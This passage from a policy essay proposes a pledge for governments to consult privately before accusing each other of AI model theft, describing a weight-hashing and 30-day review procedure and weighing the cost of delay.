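A pledge could require governments to consult each other before making a public accusation. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly used the Standing Consultative Commission, created in 1972, to question each other privately about suspicious military activity. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 could carry questions about model theft, if both sides accepted that a theft counts as an incident.

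The accuser might begin by asking the accused government about the suspect model, naming the model it resembles but not explaining what raised the suspicion. If the suspect model is public, the question would reveal almost nothing about the accuser's intelligence sources. The accused government would have a day to deposit a hash of the suspect model's weights, so that it couldn't alter them unnoticed, and perhaps 30 days to offer a comparison of the two models, a training record or interviews. If it refused, the accuser could publish the question and the refusal.

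Consultation would be most useful for false alarms, since a developer with good records could clear itself before either government had staked its reputation on the case. The main drawback is delay. In the earlier example of a model useful for a year and a theft discovered after 122 days, the response prevented the thief from running the copy for 63 of a possible 355 days, or about 18%. Adding 30 days of consultation would cut this to 33 days, or about 9%. Asking would also warn a guilty state, which could use the time to hide other copies or look for the informant. A pledge should therefore let the accuser keep investigating and prepare its response while it waits for an answer.
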